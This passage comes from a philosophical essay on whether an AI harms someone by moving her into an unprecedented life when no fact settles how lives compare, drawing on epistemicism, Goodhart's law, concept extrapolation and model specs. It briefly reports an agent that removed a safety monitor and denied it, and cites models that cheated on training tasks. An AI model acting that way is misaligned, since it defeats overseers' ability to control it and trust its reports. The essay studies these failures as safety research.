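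Even so, checking people separately isn't enough. Suppose an AI moves Alpha from (50, 50) to (90, 5) and Beth from (50, 50) to (5, 90). Each new life scores between 39 and 56, depending on the weight, so neither woman is determinately worse off. But "well-being" means the same thing for both of them, so we have to use the same weight for both, and their scores then always add up to 95, down from 100. At a weight of 0.4, Alpha is worse off; at 0.6, Beth is; and at 0.5, they both are. So the AI has determinately made at least one of them worse off, although there is no fact about which.

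| Weight on happiness | Alpha at (90, 5) | Beth at (5, 90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39 | 56 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 39 | 95 |

Neither Alpha nor Beth can truthfully say, "You have made me worse off," but together they can truthfully say, "You have made at least one of us worse off." It would be odd for the AI to reply that nothing has been lost. The defender therefore needs to check the group as well as each of its members, and the AI has to pass both checks. Checking only the group would miss the harm to Alpha's neighbour, and checking only individuals would miss the harm to Alpha and Beth.

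Broome suggests another way out for people attracted to neutrality. Even if a couple could make the world better by having a child, they may do nothing wrong by choosing not to, because they may have no responsibility to improve the world in that way. The intuition of neutrality might then be partly about responsibility rather than goodness. A defender could similarly say that an AI isn't responsible for differences in well-being that no fact settles. But the couple are declining to create someone, whereas the AI is changing the life of someone who already exists. If it has a responsibility not to harm her, that responsibility doesn't obviously disappear when the harm is indeterminate.

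### The version that survives

A modest version of the no-loss argument still holds. Suppose that an AI moves Alpha into a life that is not determinately worse than her present life or any earlier one. Suppose also that it had no determinately better life to give her, and that determinate benefits justify any determinate loss its plan as a whole causes to a person or a group. Then nobody can show that the AI has made anyone worse off without justification. Williams's rule about permission also supports this conclusion if the AI's earlier choices fit a single admissible weight too.

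In this version, the claim is only that nobody can point to an unjustified loss in a particular plan. It no longer implies that nothing is lost, and it doesn't cover unprecedented lives in general. An AI can't count Alpha's move as a change of zero in value and add it to other such changes, because two such moves can add up to a plain loss, either to Alpha herself or to Alpha and Beth together.

The surviving version also requires much more of the AI than the original argument did. The AI would have to know Alpha's history, the other lives it could have given her, and the effects on everyone else. An AI moving one person might manage this, but if several companies were each moving millions of people, none could do it without knowing what the others had done.

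## Whether an AI could tell where the clear region ends

Even with all that information, an AI would have to know which comparisons between lives are indeterminate. The no-loss argument applies only where no fact makes a life worse. If such a fact exists but the AI doesn't know it, moving Alpha could harm her by making her life worse. The clear-region rule has a similar problem, since an AI can't stay inside the region if it can't tell where the region ends.

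The evidence would look much the same whether no weighting is correct or one is correct but ordinary lives don't reveal which. In both cases, we would expect the AI to find several weightings that fit what people say about ordinary lives but give different results for Alpha's simulation.

### Could there be a hidden boundary?

*Epistemicism* is Williamson's view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. Williams uses a row of colour patches to explain why we cannot. Suppose someone believes that patch 545 is the last blue one. She may be right, but the boundary depends on how the whole community uses "blue". If people she has never met had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere, and she would still have picked patch 545. Because she could so easily have been wrong, her belief is not knowledge even if it is true.

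If well-being works like this, the correct weight on happiness might be exactly 0.47, and Alpha would be better off in the simulation, though nobody could know it. A more capable AI might not know it either. It could read everything ever written about good lives, but it would also need the rule that turns this usage into an exact weight, and nobody has stated that rule.

Williams thinks that epistemicism has a special difficulty with moral words. He relies on a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about a planet much like ours called Twin Earth. In it, people on Earth use the word "permissible" according to the consequences of actions. People on Twin Earth use it according to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Both populations use the word to guide action and to praise and blame each other.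 A visitor from Earth would conclude that people on Twin Earth had different moral opinions, not that they were talking about something else. The word therefore seems to refer to the same thing in both places, even though people use it very differently. But Williamson's explanation of our ignorance requires tiny differences in usage to change what a vague word refers to.

An epistemicist could reply that a word might resist large changes and still be sensitive to small ones. Williams compares this to a stone lying loosely in a hollow, which we can shift by a few millimetres but not by metres. He answers that the thought experiment seems just as convincing if the two populations differ only about borderline cases.

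The objection may also apply to "well-being". Suppose the inhabitants of Twin Earth give personal ties more weight than we do when they judge how well a life is going, and use these judgements as we do in bringing up children and caring for friends. I think we would say that they disagree with us about what makes a life good. If so, the meaning of "well-being" is as stable as that of "permissible", and Williamson's explanation fails for both. Alexander, however, described his Mr. Red and Ms. Green as having learned different concepts of happiness. If he is right, the meaning of "happiness" does shift with small differences in usage, as Williamson's explanation requires. So anyone who uses Alexander's story to argue that there is no fact about Alpha's prospects has to explain why it doesn't support a hidden fact equally well.

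Williams's objection doesn't rule out other ways of treating indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. The one he finds most promising comes from Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, who discuss claims about the future. It may not yet be settled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but we can still be fairly confident that they won't. If Alpha's case is similar, an AI could reasonably assign probabilities to the different weightings even though no fact makes any of them correct. Philosophers haven't settled which of these accounts is right, and an AI couldn't do so by collecting more data about Alpha.

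### What an uncertain AI would do

Suppose one weighting is correct, and the AI thinks the weight on happiness is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The unprecedented life still averages 55, as it did when the AI spread its confidence over the whole range. An AI that maximises the average would therefore move Alpha out of her present life, which scores 50. So ignorance alone favours the move, which may surprise people who think ignorance is a reason to be careful.

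This result does not require even odds. Moving from the present life to the unprecedented one has a higher average than staying as long as the AI gives the weight of 0.6 a probability above about 22 percent. If the AI can also offer the ordinary improvement, the unprecedented life has the highest average only when this probability is above about 73 percent. An uncertain AI would thus usually prefer the ordinary improvement because its average is higher, not because the AI is cautious.

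Williams would let the AI average over uncertain facts but not over uncertain values. In his example, an agent chooses between an action with an expected value of 0.8 and an outcome that is worth 1 if a certain condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and it is borderline whether the condition holds. If the uncertainty is factual, an agent who gives the condition even odds should value the outcome at 0.5 and choose the action. If the uncertainty is about values, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't know which choice is right.

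Williams assumes epistemicism and is inclined to treat vagueness in moral rules as factual uncertainty, because we know the rule and are unsure only how it applies. He admits he knows of no compelling argument either way. He also uses Alpha's simulation as an example of uncertainty about values, and on that reading the figure of 55 has no authority.

There is also some evidence that these comparisons aren't matters of probability. If two options had exactly the same expected value, adding a small bonus to one would settle the choice, just as it would break a true tie, but people facing hard choices remain torn after such a bonus. This suggests that they aren't merely uncertain, at least if we represent uncertainty with exact probabilities. But people rarely have exact probabilities, so they might stay torn for that reason even if there were a fact about how the options compare.

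If averaging is legitimate, people who want the AI to hold back need another premise. The best candidate is about what happens when an AI searches for lives with very high scores.

### Why a very high score can be a bad sign

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once people use it to guide their choices. One reason, according to Franklin and colleagues, is that choosing whatever scores highest selects for what we want but also for any gap between the measure and what we want. In *extremal Goodhart*, the search for high scores reaches cases so far from ordinary ones that the measure no longer tracks the goal.

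In an invented example, an AI is looking for a new life for someone whose current life is worth 50. It considers 100 ordinary lives, all truly worth 50, and its estimates of their worth are typically off by about one point. It also considers 100 very strange lives, all truly worth only 40, and its estimates of these are typically off by ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will average about 52.5 among the ordinary lives and about 65 among the strange ones. The AI will therefore almost always choose a strange life, leaving the person ten points worse off.

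The AI made this mistake because it searched many strange designs and picked the one with the highest estimate. If it had taken one strange design at random, the estimate would have been 40 on average, which is correct. A larger search makes the error worse. With 10,000 strange designs, the winner would have an estimated score of about 78 but would still be worth 40.

The AI should correct for this, but to do so it has to know how large its errors are. If it knows that its estimates of strange lives are off by ten points, it should treat a score of 65 as mostly error. But it has learned the size of its errors from lives that people have actually lived. If it assumes that its estimates of strange lives are as reliable as its estimates of ordinary ones, it won't correct them nearly enough. This is a good reason for caution. The AI can still average, but it should doubt its estimates of the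 kinds of lives it has no record of.

However, the argument applies only if the AI could be wrong about something. If no fact settles which weight between 0.4 and 0.6 happiness should get, choosing 0.6 can't be an error. The AI can still be wrong about how happy Alpha will be, or about the limits of that range. If people's judgements also allow a weight of 0.35, for example, the unprecedented life could score as little as 41.5. So the argument supports caution about real AI systems whether or not there is a hidden fact about the weight. It doesn't apply to the idealised AI that makes no mistakes about either life, and that is the case where the no-loss argument looks strongest.

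Recent research shows that training a language model to have more of one good quality can make others worse. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more flattering and made substantially more errors. It also cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave much more widely. But Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) found that training on certain positive traits can improve a model's behaviour in general. None of these studies measured how fast errors grow at extreme scores, so they support the worry about a broken link better than they support any particular limit on how far an AI should go.

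### Measuring how much the rules disagree

An AI could check whether the different ways of extending its instructions still agree, instead of estimating its errors directly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has worked on this idea for some years, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the faces and words match, the AI doesn't need to determine which of them earns the reward. Once it can change the words, it can produce a miserable face with "happy" written across it. Armstrong wants the AI to detect at this point that its goal has more than one possible meaning, and to list those meanings.

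His method for deciding when the candidates have come too far apart has four steps:

1. Collect the scoring rules that fit the cases people have already labelled.
2. Give each rule a weight, which falls the worse the rule fits the labels and the more complicated it is. In symbols, the weight is exp(−*d* − *c*), where *d* measures the misfit and *c* the complexity.
3. Work out the best score the AI could achieve under each rule if it followed that rule alone, and take the weighted average of these scores. Then work out the best score it could achieve under the weighted mix of all the rules.
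4. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the difference passes a threshold, become conservative or ask people for guidance.

The difference can't be negative, because a single option can't do better under any rule than the option chosen for that rule. It is zero when one option is best under all the rules.

In our example, suppose two rules fit the labelled cases equally well, and one gives happiness a weight of 0.4 while the other gives it 0.6. An equal mix of the two gives it a weight of 0.5.

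| Lives the AI can offer | Best at 0.4 | Best at 0.6 | Average of the two | Best under the mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) and (60, 58) | 58.8 | 59.2 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| (50, 50), (60, 58) and (100, 10) | 58.8 | 64 | 61.4 | 59 | 2.4 |
| (50, 50) and (100, 10) | 50 | 64 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| (50, 50) and (52, 48) | 50 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50 | 0.2 |
| (40, 40) and (100, 10) | 46 | 64 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

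With a threshold of 1, the AI would go ahead with the ordinary improvement when that is the only new life available, and would stop to think whenever the unprecedented life was an option for Alpha. It would ignore the trivial disagreement about (52, 48), as any sensible version of the clear-region rule must. But someone has to choose the threshold, and an AI with a threshold of 3 would not stop to think in any of these cases.

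In the last row, the difference is zero because both rules rank the unprecedented life above a life at (40, 40), even though their scores for it are 18 points apart. The method therefore detects disagreement about what to do, not about how well a life goes. An AI that used it would be following the relaxed clear-region rule, which allows any change that is better on every weighting. Defenders of the strict rule would need to look at the spread of scores for each life instead.

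When the alarm goes off, a conservative AI could judge each option by its lowest score, and so give Alpha the ordinary improvement. It could also ask people about the cases that best distinguish the rules. Their answers might be evidence about the correct weight if there is one and it is unknown. Otherwise, the answers can only add a new label that people could just as well have given differently. An AI that can predict those answers may also be able to steer them.

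Sometimes more knowledge removes the disagreement. Suppose an AI has learned to make people happy and to enforce the law, but has never had to choose between them. It might later work out that its designers reward both for the same reason, and use that reason to choose when the two conflict. A shared reason could also settle conflicts between happiness and personal ties, although nobody has yet found one.

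### What agreement leaves out

The alarm can fail to go off when the rules are wrong. Suppose the AI's labelled cases include only lives in which happiness and agency-and-attachment almost match. A rule that counts only happiness will fit these cases nearly as well as a balanced one, and it is simpler. If the happiness rule gets 90 percent of the weight and the balanced rule gets 10 percent, the difference for Alpha's three options falls to 0.4. The AI then raises no alarm and sends her to the simulation, based on a rule that our own judgements about ordinary lives exclude.

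Every rule could also leave out the same thing. If all the friends in the labelled cases are real people, the AI may never have had to decide whether a simulated friend counts. It might then score Alpha's simulated life at (100, 100). Every weighting would give the same result, and the question that troubles the observer in Williams's story would not come up.

Armstrong reports a simple experiment that shows how this can happen. An AI has to tell pictures of two zeros, one above the other, from pictures of two ones. People see two features in each picture, the top digit and the bottom digit. The AI could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero, and which ones it learns to separate depends on the other pictures it sees. If some show a zero above a one, it has a basis for separating top from bottom. By analogy, an AI that has never seen real company without simulated company,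 or the reverse, has no basis for distinguishing them. An AI that separated every feature it could find might instead find some disagreement among them in almost any choice.

Real systems have made the first kind of mistake. Franklin and colleagues mention a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but was actually detecting the tubes doctors use to treat them. The two appeared together in the images, so the program did well until someone looked into how it worked.

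Even a well-chosen set of rules can't show why the rules disagree. In the interview, Armstrong notes that some old concepts have one natural successor and others have several. The concept of energy carried over clearly from Newton's physics to Einstein's, but "temperature" now has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold, and neither is a mistake. He doesn't believe human value has a true essence for an AI to find. An epistemicist could accept every number in the table and still hold that one of the two weightings is correct.

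This matters much more to the no-loss argument than to the clear-region rule. A defender of the clear-region rule can tell an AI to stop wherever the reasonable rules disagree, whether or not there is a hidden fact. But a defender of the no-loss argument has to show that there is no such fact, and no measure of disagreement can show that. If the AI treats an unknown fact as no fact, it may make Alpha worse off and wrongly report that nothing was lost. If it makes the opposite mistake and avoids pushing her into a life that no fact makes worse, she might lose a chance at something she wanted, but the clear-region rule's reason for stopping would still hold.

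### Keeping to familiar ground

A cruder method would ignore the rules and measure how far a life is from those that people have already lived. Developers similarly penalise a language model during training for moving too far from the behaviour of an earlier version. In the example, an AI might offer Alpha only lives within 20 points of ordinary ones on each score.

Keeping to familiar lives would rule out the unprecedented life without requiring anyone to list the possible weightings. It would also catch some cases in which every rule leaves out the same consideration, because a life with only simulated friends is unfamiliar even if it scores well under all of them. It is therefore a better defence against extreme scores that come from error. But it would also forbid a life at (100, 100) that was clearly better in every respect, which is a serious drawback. Someone also has to decide how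 to measure distance from familiar lives, since a life inside a simulation may be very close to an ordinary one in daily experience but very far from it in where that experience comes from.

Familiar behaviour can also be dangerous when the world changes. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that learned the nineteenth-century definition of death, on which a person dies when the heart stops. In a modern hospital, it would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients. The AI hasn't done anything new, but surgeons can now stop a patient's heart without killing the patient. Similarly, an AI could help millions of people in familiar ways, one request at a time, and still leave them with lives unlike any that people have lived before.

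The two methods fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use both. An AI could proceed without further checks if a life is familiar and the rules agree, and stop if the life is strange and the rules disagree. The hard cases are strange lives that pass every rule. The agreement is then only as reliable as the AI's list of rules, so someone should look for what the list has missed before anyone moves into such a life.

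### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to write guidance for situations that their instructions to models don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the aim is for models to understand human values and apply them in unfamiliar situations.

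*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked and help her reflect. But it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made, so it would have to ask her even if it were certain she would say yes. For Alpha, this is close to the view that only the person concerned may choose.

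OpenAI's earlier document *Our approach to the Model Spec* also counts against an AI moving people into different lives on its own initiative. In it, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. A model that followed this guidance would not look for better lives to put people in, regardless of how those lives scored.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic nevertheless asks Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, even if its own moral reasoning leads to unusual conclusions. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh how reversible a harm would be, among other factors.

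OpenAI relies mainly on human control to recover from mistakes. Its models must support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and must normally treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects. These rules help people stop an AI that is making a mistake, but they do less for someone like Alpha, since shutting down the AI wouldn't give her back the values she had before she entered the simulation.

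None of this guidance gives a model a way to recognise when no fact makes one life better than another. More generally, Mowshowitz thinks that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when those considerations conflict. Alexander's child had the same difficulty with the word "happy". A model that learns from such examples could follow any of several rules, and developers wouldn't see which until it met an unusual case.

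Models also don't always follow the guidance they have. OpenAI has admitted that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### From written values to behaviour

Liu and colleagues tested whether anyone can predict what a model will learn from such a document. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on one value at a time. For 49 of the values they used two training methods, one that rewards the better of two answers and one that gives the model good answers to imitate. They then put the trained models into thousands of invented scenarios where two values conflict, and measured how training on one value had changed the model's adherence to each of the others.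 A score of 0.5 means that training had closed half of the gap between the model's behaviour and perfect adherence to the other value.

Similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted these side effects. Its rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.05, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied each value did much better, at 0.45, though still well below the 0.89 that the researchers estimated as the ceiling for methods of this kind.

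The experiment didn't include unprecedented lives, or any situation in which no fact settles the answer. But if a value's wording is a poor guide to how training on it affects a model's other values in invented but understandable dilemmas, we shouldn't expect it to be a better guide for Alpha. A developer who writes "respect human agency" can't tell from the wording how a model trained on it will treat happiness or honesty when either conflicts with something else. For the same reason, an AI's ability to recite the clear-region rule would be weak evidence that it will stop where the clear region ends.

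Liu and colleagues also found that the models organised the values in very similar ways. The pattern of similarities between values in one model had an average correlation of 0.84 with the pattern in another. They see this as early evidence that different models share a map of values, which would make the effects of training easier to study. But a shared map could also make it harder to find the edge of the clear region by asking several AI systems and looking for disagreement. The systems may share the map's gaps, and could all rate a strange life as good for the same bad reason.

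### Letting an institution draw the line

Another response is to have someone set the boundary instead of trying to find it. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, as general limits for situations nobody foresaw. An act complies with these rights if and only if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. The AI learns to predict the adjudicators' rulings and discards any plan it expects them to forbid, so they would have to hear only a small minority of cases.

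This is attractive where there may be no fact to discover, because a court can give an authoritative answer to a question that had none before, as legislators do when they redefine death. The AI then has something definite to predict. The limits would also be easier to apply to Alpha's case than a theory of well-being, because adjudicators could forbid an AI to move her against her will without first deciding whether the simulation would be good for her.

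But the AI would learn to predict rulings from past cases, and the first unprecedented life would be unlike any of them. Several ways of extending the case law might fit equally well, so the AI would still need something like Armstrong's alarm to know when to send a case to the adjudicators instead of predicting their ruling. The adjudicators could then reasonably rule either way. They would have the authority to decide what the AI may do, but their ruling wouldn't make Alpha's new life better or worse than her old one.

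## Whether the lives people already have deserve special weight

A court with no other basis for deciding would probably leave Alpha in her present life, and many people would do the same. That life already exists and includes people who would miss her, while the simulation is only an offer. If that difference matters, it might determine what an AI should do even when no fact about well-being does. Defenders of precaution who count only losses relative to the present life also need an argument that the present life deserves special weight.

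### Staying put unless the new life is clearly better

In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley studied people who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. He assumed that they keep their current plan unless an alternative is better on every set of probabilities they take seriously, and he called this inertia. We can adapt this into a rule for an AI by replacing probabilities with admissible weightings, so that the AI moves a person out of her current life only if the new life is better on every admissible weighting.

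| Life now | Life on offer | Change in score | Inertia rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present life (50, 50) | Ordinary improvement (60, 58) | +8.8 to +9.2 | Move |
| Present life (50, 50) | Unprecedented life (100, 10) | −4 to +14 | Stay |
| Unprecedented life (100, 10) | Present life (50, 50) | −14 to +4 | Stay |
| Unprecedented life (100, 10) | Ordinary improvement (60, 58) | −4.8 to +12.8 | Stay |
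| A poor life (40, 40) | Unprecedented life (100, 10) | +6 to +24 | Move |

The rule allows the ordinary improvement and keeps Alpha out of the simulation. It is more permissive than the strict clear-region rule because it lets someone at (40, 40) enter the unprecedented life. But if Alpha has a sister who has lived in the simulation for twenty years, the rule keeps the sister there, even if the AI could give her the ordinary improvement instead. The sisters face a choice between the same two lives, and each must keep the one she happens to have.

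This is consistent, since the rule never implies that either life is better. The rule also prevents the two-step losses that are a problem for the no-loss argument. Every move it allows is a gain on every weighting, so no series of moves can leave anyone worse off, and the AI doesn't need to know which lives a person has had before. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes a related defence by the economist Michael Mandler, who thinks favouring the status quo can stop people with incomplete preferences from missing outcomes they would strictly prefer.

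Taken literally, the rule blocks even the trivial swap from (50, 50) to (52, 48). It also makes the order of offers matter. Someone at (40, 40) will accept whichever she hears about first, the simulation or the ordinary improvement, and then have to refuse the other. An AI could therefore decide which life she ends up with by choosing which to mention first. If it has to present both at once, the rule permits her to choose either.

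Preventing losses isn't a reason to favor the status quo either. An AI that fixed the weight on happiness at 0.5 and never changed it would also avoid every such series of losses, and it would move Alpha into the simulation. To prefer inertia to a fixed weight, we need a reason to care about the lives people already have.

### Cohen's defence of existing value

The best-known reason for giving existing lives special weight comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he carved it from a unique material and later realised that he could have used the same material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cares only about the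 amount of beauty in the world would let him destroy *David* to make *Eve*. Cohen would object that *David* matters as the particular thing it is, and not only for the beauty it contains.

Cohen calls this "particular value" and distinguishes it from "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress does for the bride. He also thinks that people should accept some things as given. None of these reasons is absolute. A family shouldn't replace an old, arthritic dog with a livelier puppy, but if the dog is blind, deaf and in pain, it may be right to put her down, and the family should still mourn her.

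Cohen also had human enhancement in mind. He imagines a man replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls the scene ghastly. He wouldn't even want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

If this bias works as a flat bonus for existing things, it either leaves Alpha's case unsettled or blocks ordinary improvements too. Bader's (2013) review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* treats the bias this way, so that a replacement is justified only if the gain in value exceeds the bonus. Suppose Alpha's present life gets a bonus of 5 points. The simulation would change her score by between −4 and +14, depending on the weighting, so there is still no fact about whether the gain exceeds the bonus. Staying is better on every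 weighting only if the bonus is more than 14 points, but a bonus that large also rules out the ordinary improvement, which gains her only about 9.

Cohen's examples suggest a more precise version, which gives the bonus to the particular things a change would destroy. Alpha keeps her friends, work and home under the ordinary improvement but loses them in the simulation. Her agency-and-attachment score measures only the strength of her real ties, not whom they are with. If those particular friendships are worth more than 14 extra points, staying is determinately better than entering the simulation, and the ordinary improvement remains available.

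This gives the same verdicts as the inertia rule and a reason for them, but it depends on a large number that nobody knows how to find. We would have to weigh Alpha's bond with these particular people against the happiness on offer, and our idea of well-being may be no more precise about that comparison than about the original weights. The extra value also may not count as Alpha's own well-being. An AI concerned only with how well Alpha's life goes for her could count the personal value of her friendships, but it is less clear that it could count their particular value.

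Another problem Bader raises is that a replacement also earns a bonus once it exists. Before the move, we should regret what Alpha is about to lose, but afterwards the valuable things in her new life have the same protection, and perhaps we should be glad she went. He suggests that irreplaceable things have a status that we must respect and can't capture by adding points. That would be a reason for an AI not to sweep aside what Alpha cherishes, but a weaker reason against her giving it up herself.

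Much of the appeal of Cohen's examples may come from the history of the objects in them. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo carves *Eve* from leftover material, leaves *David* alone, and immediately thinks of a better sculpture that would require *Eve*'s material. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to accept in this version, although it exists and is beautiful, because nobody has had time to love it. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) similarly argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value.

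If a life deserves protection because of its history, that protection should grow over time. Alpha's sister has twenty years of memories in the simulation, so an AI should be slow to take her out. Someone who arrived yesterday has almost no history there, but plenty in the life she left. The inertia rule treats the two of them alike, so an argument from history can't support it as it stands.

### Better from where she stands

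Nebel agrees that the mere fact that something exists is a poor reason to keep it. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with the signs changed and everyone's memories adjusted. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive on it now. In the Bible, by contrast, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish that he had kept the first ones. Nebel concludes that favouring the status quo is fully rational when it responds to something valuable that a change would destroy. Alpha's friends are more like Job's children than like a traffic rule, so Alpha may have this kind of reason to keep them.

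He also defends preferences that depend on where a person starts. Alpha can rationally prefer ordinary life while she has it, and her sister can rationally prefer the simulation while she is in it, though it would be irrational for one person to hold both preferences at the same time.

What is *better* for a person may also depend on her standpoint. Nebel asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. He loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition, and he thinks these attitudes can legitimately influence the answer. A disabled person whose projects and relationships have developed around her disability may likewise be right to judge it better for her than she would have from a different standpoint.

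This could break the deadlock without any bonus. If Alpha's love of company rules out, *for her*, any weight on happiness above 0.44, staying is better on every remaining weighting. Her sister's outlook might rule out the weights below 0.44, and then her sister should stay too. But if Alpha finds her friends tedious and longs for the simulation, the same reasoning makes it better for her to go. Her outlook decides which life is better for her, and it favours the one she has only if she is attached to it. The argument therefore supports letting Alpha choose much more than it supports a rule that keeps her where she is.

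More tentatively, Nebel suggests that when options have no coherent ranking, we may have to compare each of them with the status quo. The philosopher Larry Temkin gives the example of a committee filling a post, where any of the applicants would be better than leaving it empty. The committee could pick whoever improves most on the vacancy, even if the applicants can't be ranked against each other. But there is no fact about whether the ordinary improvement or the unprecedented life improves more on Alpha's present life, so comparing them with that life doesn't decide between them.

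### Two tests for status quo bias

People's attachment to what they have can also be a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent chose their existing service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one. The two groups probably didn't both happen to have the service that suited them best.

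Bostrom and Ord offer two tests for status quo bias. The *reversal test* applies when people think that changing some parameter, such as average human intelligence, in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that most points on a scale are worse than some nearby point, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were already at one that isn't.

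The *double reversal test* adds a scenario for cases where people think both an increase and a decrease in a parameter would be bad. A natural factor is about to push the parameter one way, and we must decide whether to intervene to cancel its effect. If we should, the factor later disappears, and we must decide whether to undo our intervention. If we should not undo it, there is a strong case that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor. For example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the damage. When the poison clears, people will become more intelligent than they ever were. Nobody would add more poison to prevent that, so it seems the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

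The first test works well on ordinary improvements. Someone who opposes moving people from (50, 50) to (60, 58), and who would also oppose making them less happy and less attached, has to explain why the current levels are better than both higher and lower ones. The burdens or risks of the transition might be a good enough reason, but it isn't enough that people already live this way.

The unprecedented life involves a trade. Suppose lives lie on a line from (0, 90) through Alpha's present life to (100, 10), so that each gain of 10 points of happiness brings a loss of 8 points of agency-and-attachment. A person who won't call a move in either direction an improvement need not think that Alpha already has the best life on the line, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A life at (0, 90) scores between 36 and 54, so it is neither determinately better nor determinately worse than Alpha's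 50, and the same is true of (100, 10). No two lives on this line can be ranked, because each comparison changes direction when the weight on happiness is about 0.44. She would give the same answer wherever on the line Alpha had started, so she isn't favouring the status quo.

That answer depends on there being no fact about which weight is correct. If Williamson is right and one weight is correct, then the best life is at one end of the line or the other, unless that weight happens to make all these lives equally good. Alpha's present life is then almost certainly not the best, though nobody can tell which way she should go. A move into an unprecedented life is also a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord admit that their test gives a less definite verdict on such changes, since a wide stretch of a scale is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point.

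The test still has some force against the inertia rule. The absence of a fact may justify refusing to call the simulation better, but it doesn't explain why Alpha must stay, as the rule requires. Nebel points out that Cohen's conservatism partly answers this, because a large change in either direction would damage valuable things that already exist. The strength of that answer depends on what Alpha would lose.

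We can build a double reversal for Alpha's world. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to make people less happy and more attached to one another, moving them from (50, 50) to (25, 70). An AI gives them a permanent treatment with an equal and opposite effect, so they stay at (50, 50). Years later the chemical disappears, and people will drift to (75, 30) unless the AI removes the treatment. The right answer was obvious in the original story, but here (75, 30) scores between 48 and 57, so no fact makes it better or worse than (50, 50), which scores 50. The test therefore can't show that the treatment would have been good in the first place.

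It does reveal an ambiguity in the inertia rule. Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean the way things are now or what will happen if nobody intervenes. On the first reading the AI should remove the treatment, and on the second it should do nothing. Cohen's view fits the first reading better because, as Bader notes, it sometimes requires people to preserve valuable things, not just avoid destroying them. But an AI that followed this reading would have to intervene repeatedly to stop people's lives from gradually changing, even if they were changing on their own.

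### What people have said about posthuman lives

Philosophers debating whether technology should take people far beyond present human limits have considered some real candidates for unprecedented lives. They disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such lives, and the role of the status quo depends on who is right.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be better than ours, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity, whether for healthy life, thought or emotion, far above anything a human can now reach without new technology. He pictures someone at 170 who plays new kinds of games with her friends, works to reduce the suffering of wild animals and enjoys music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak.

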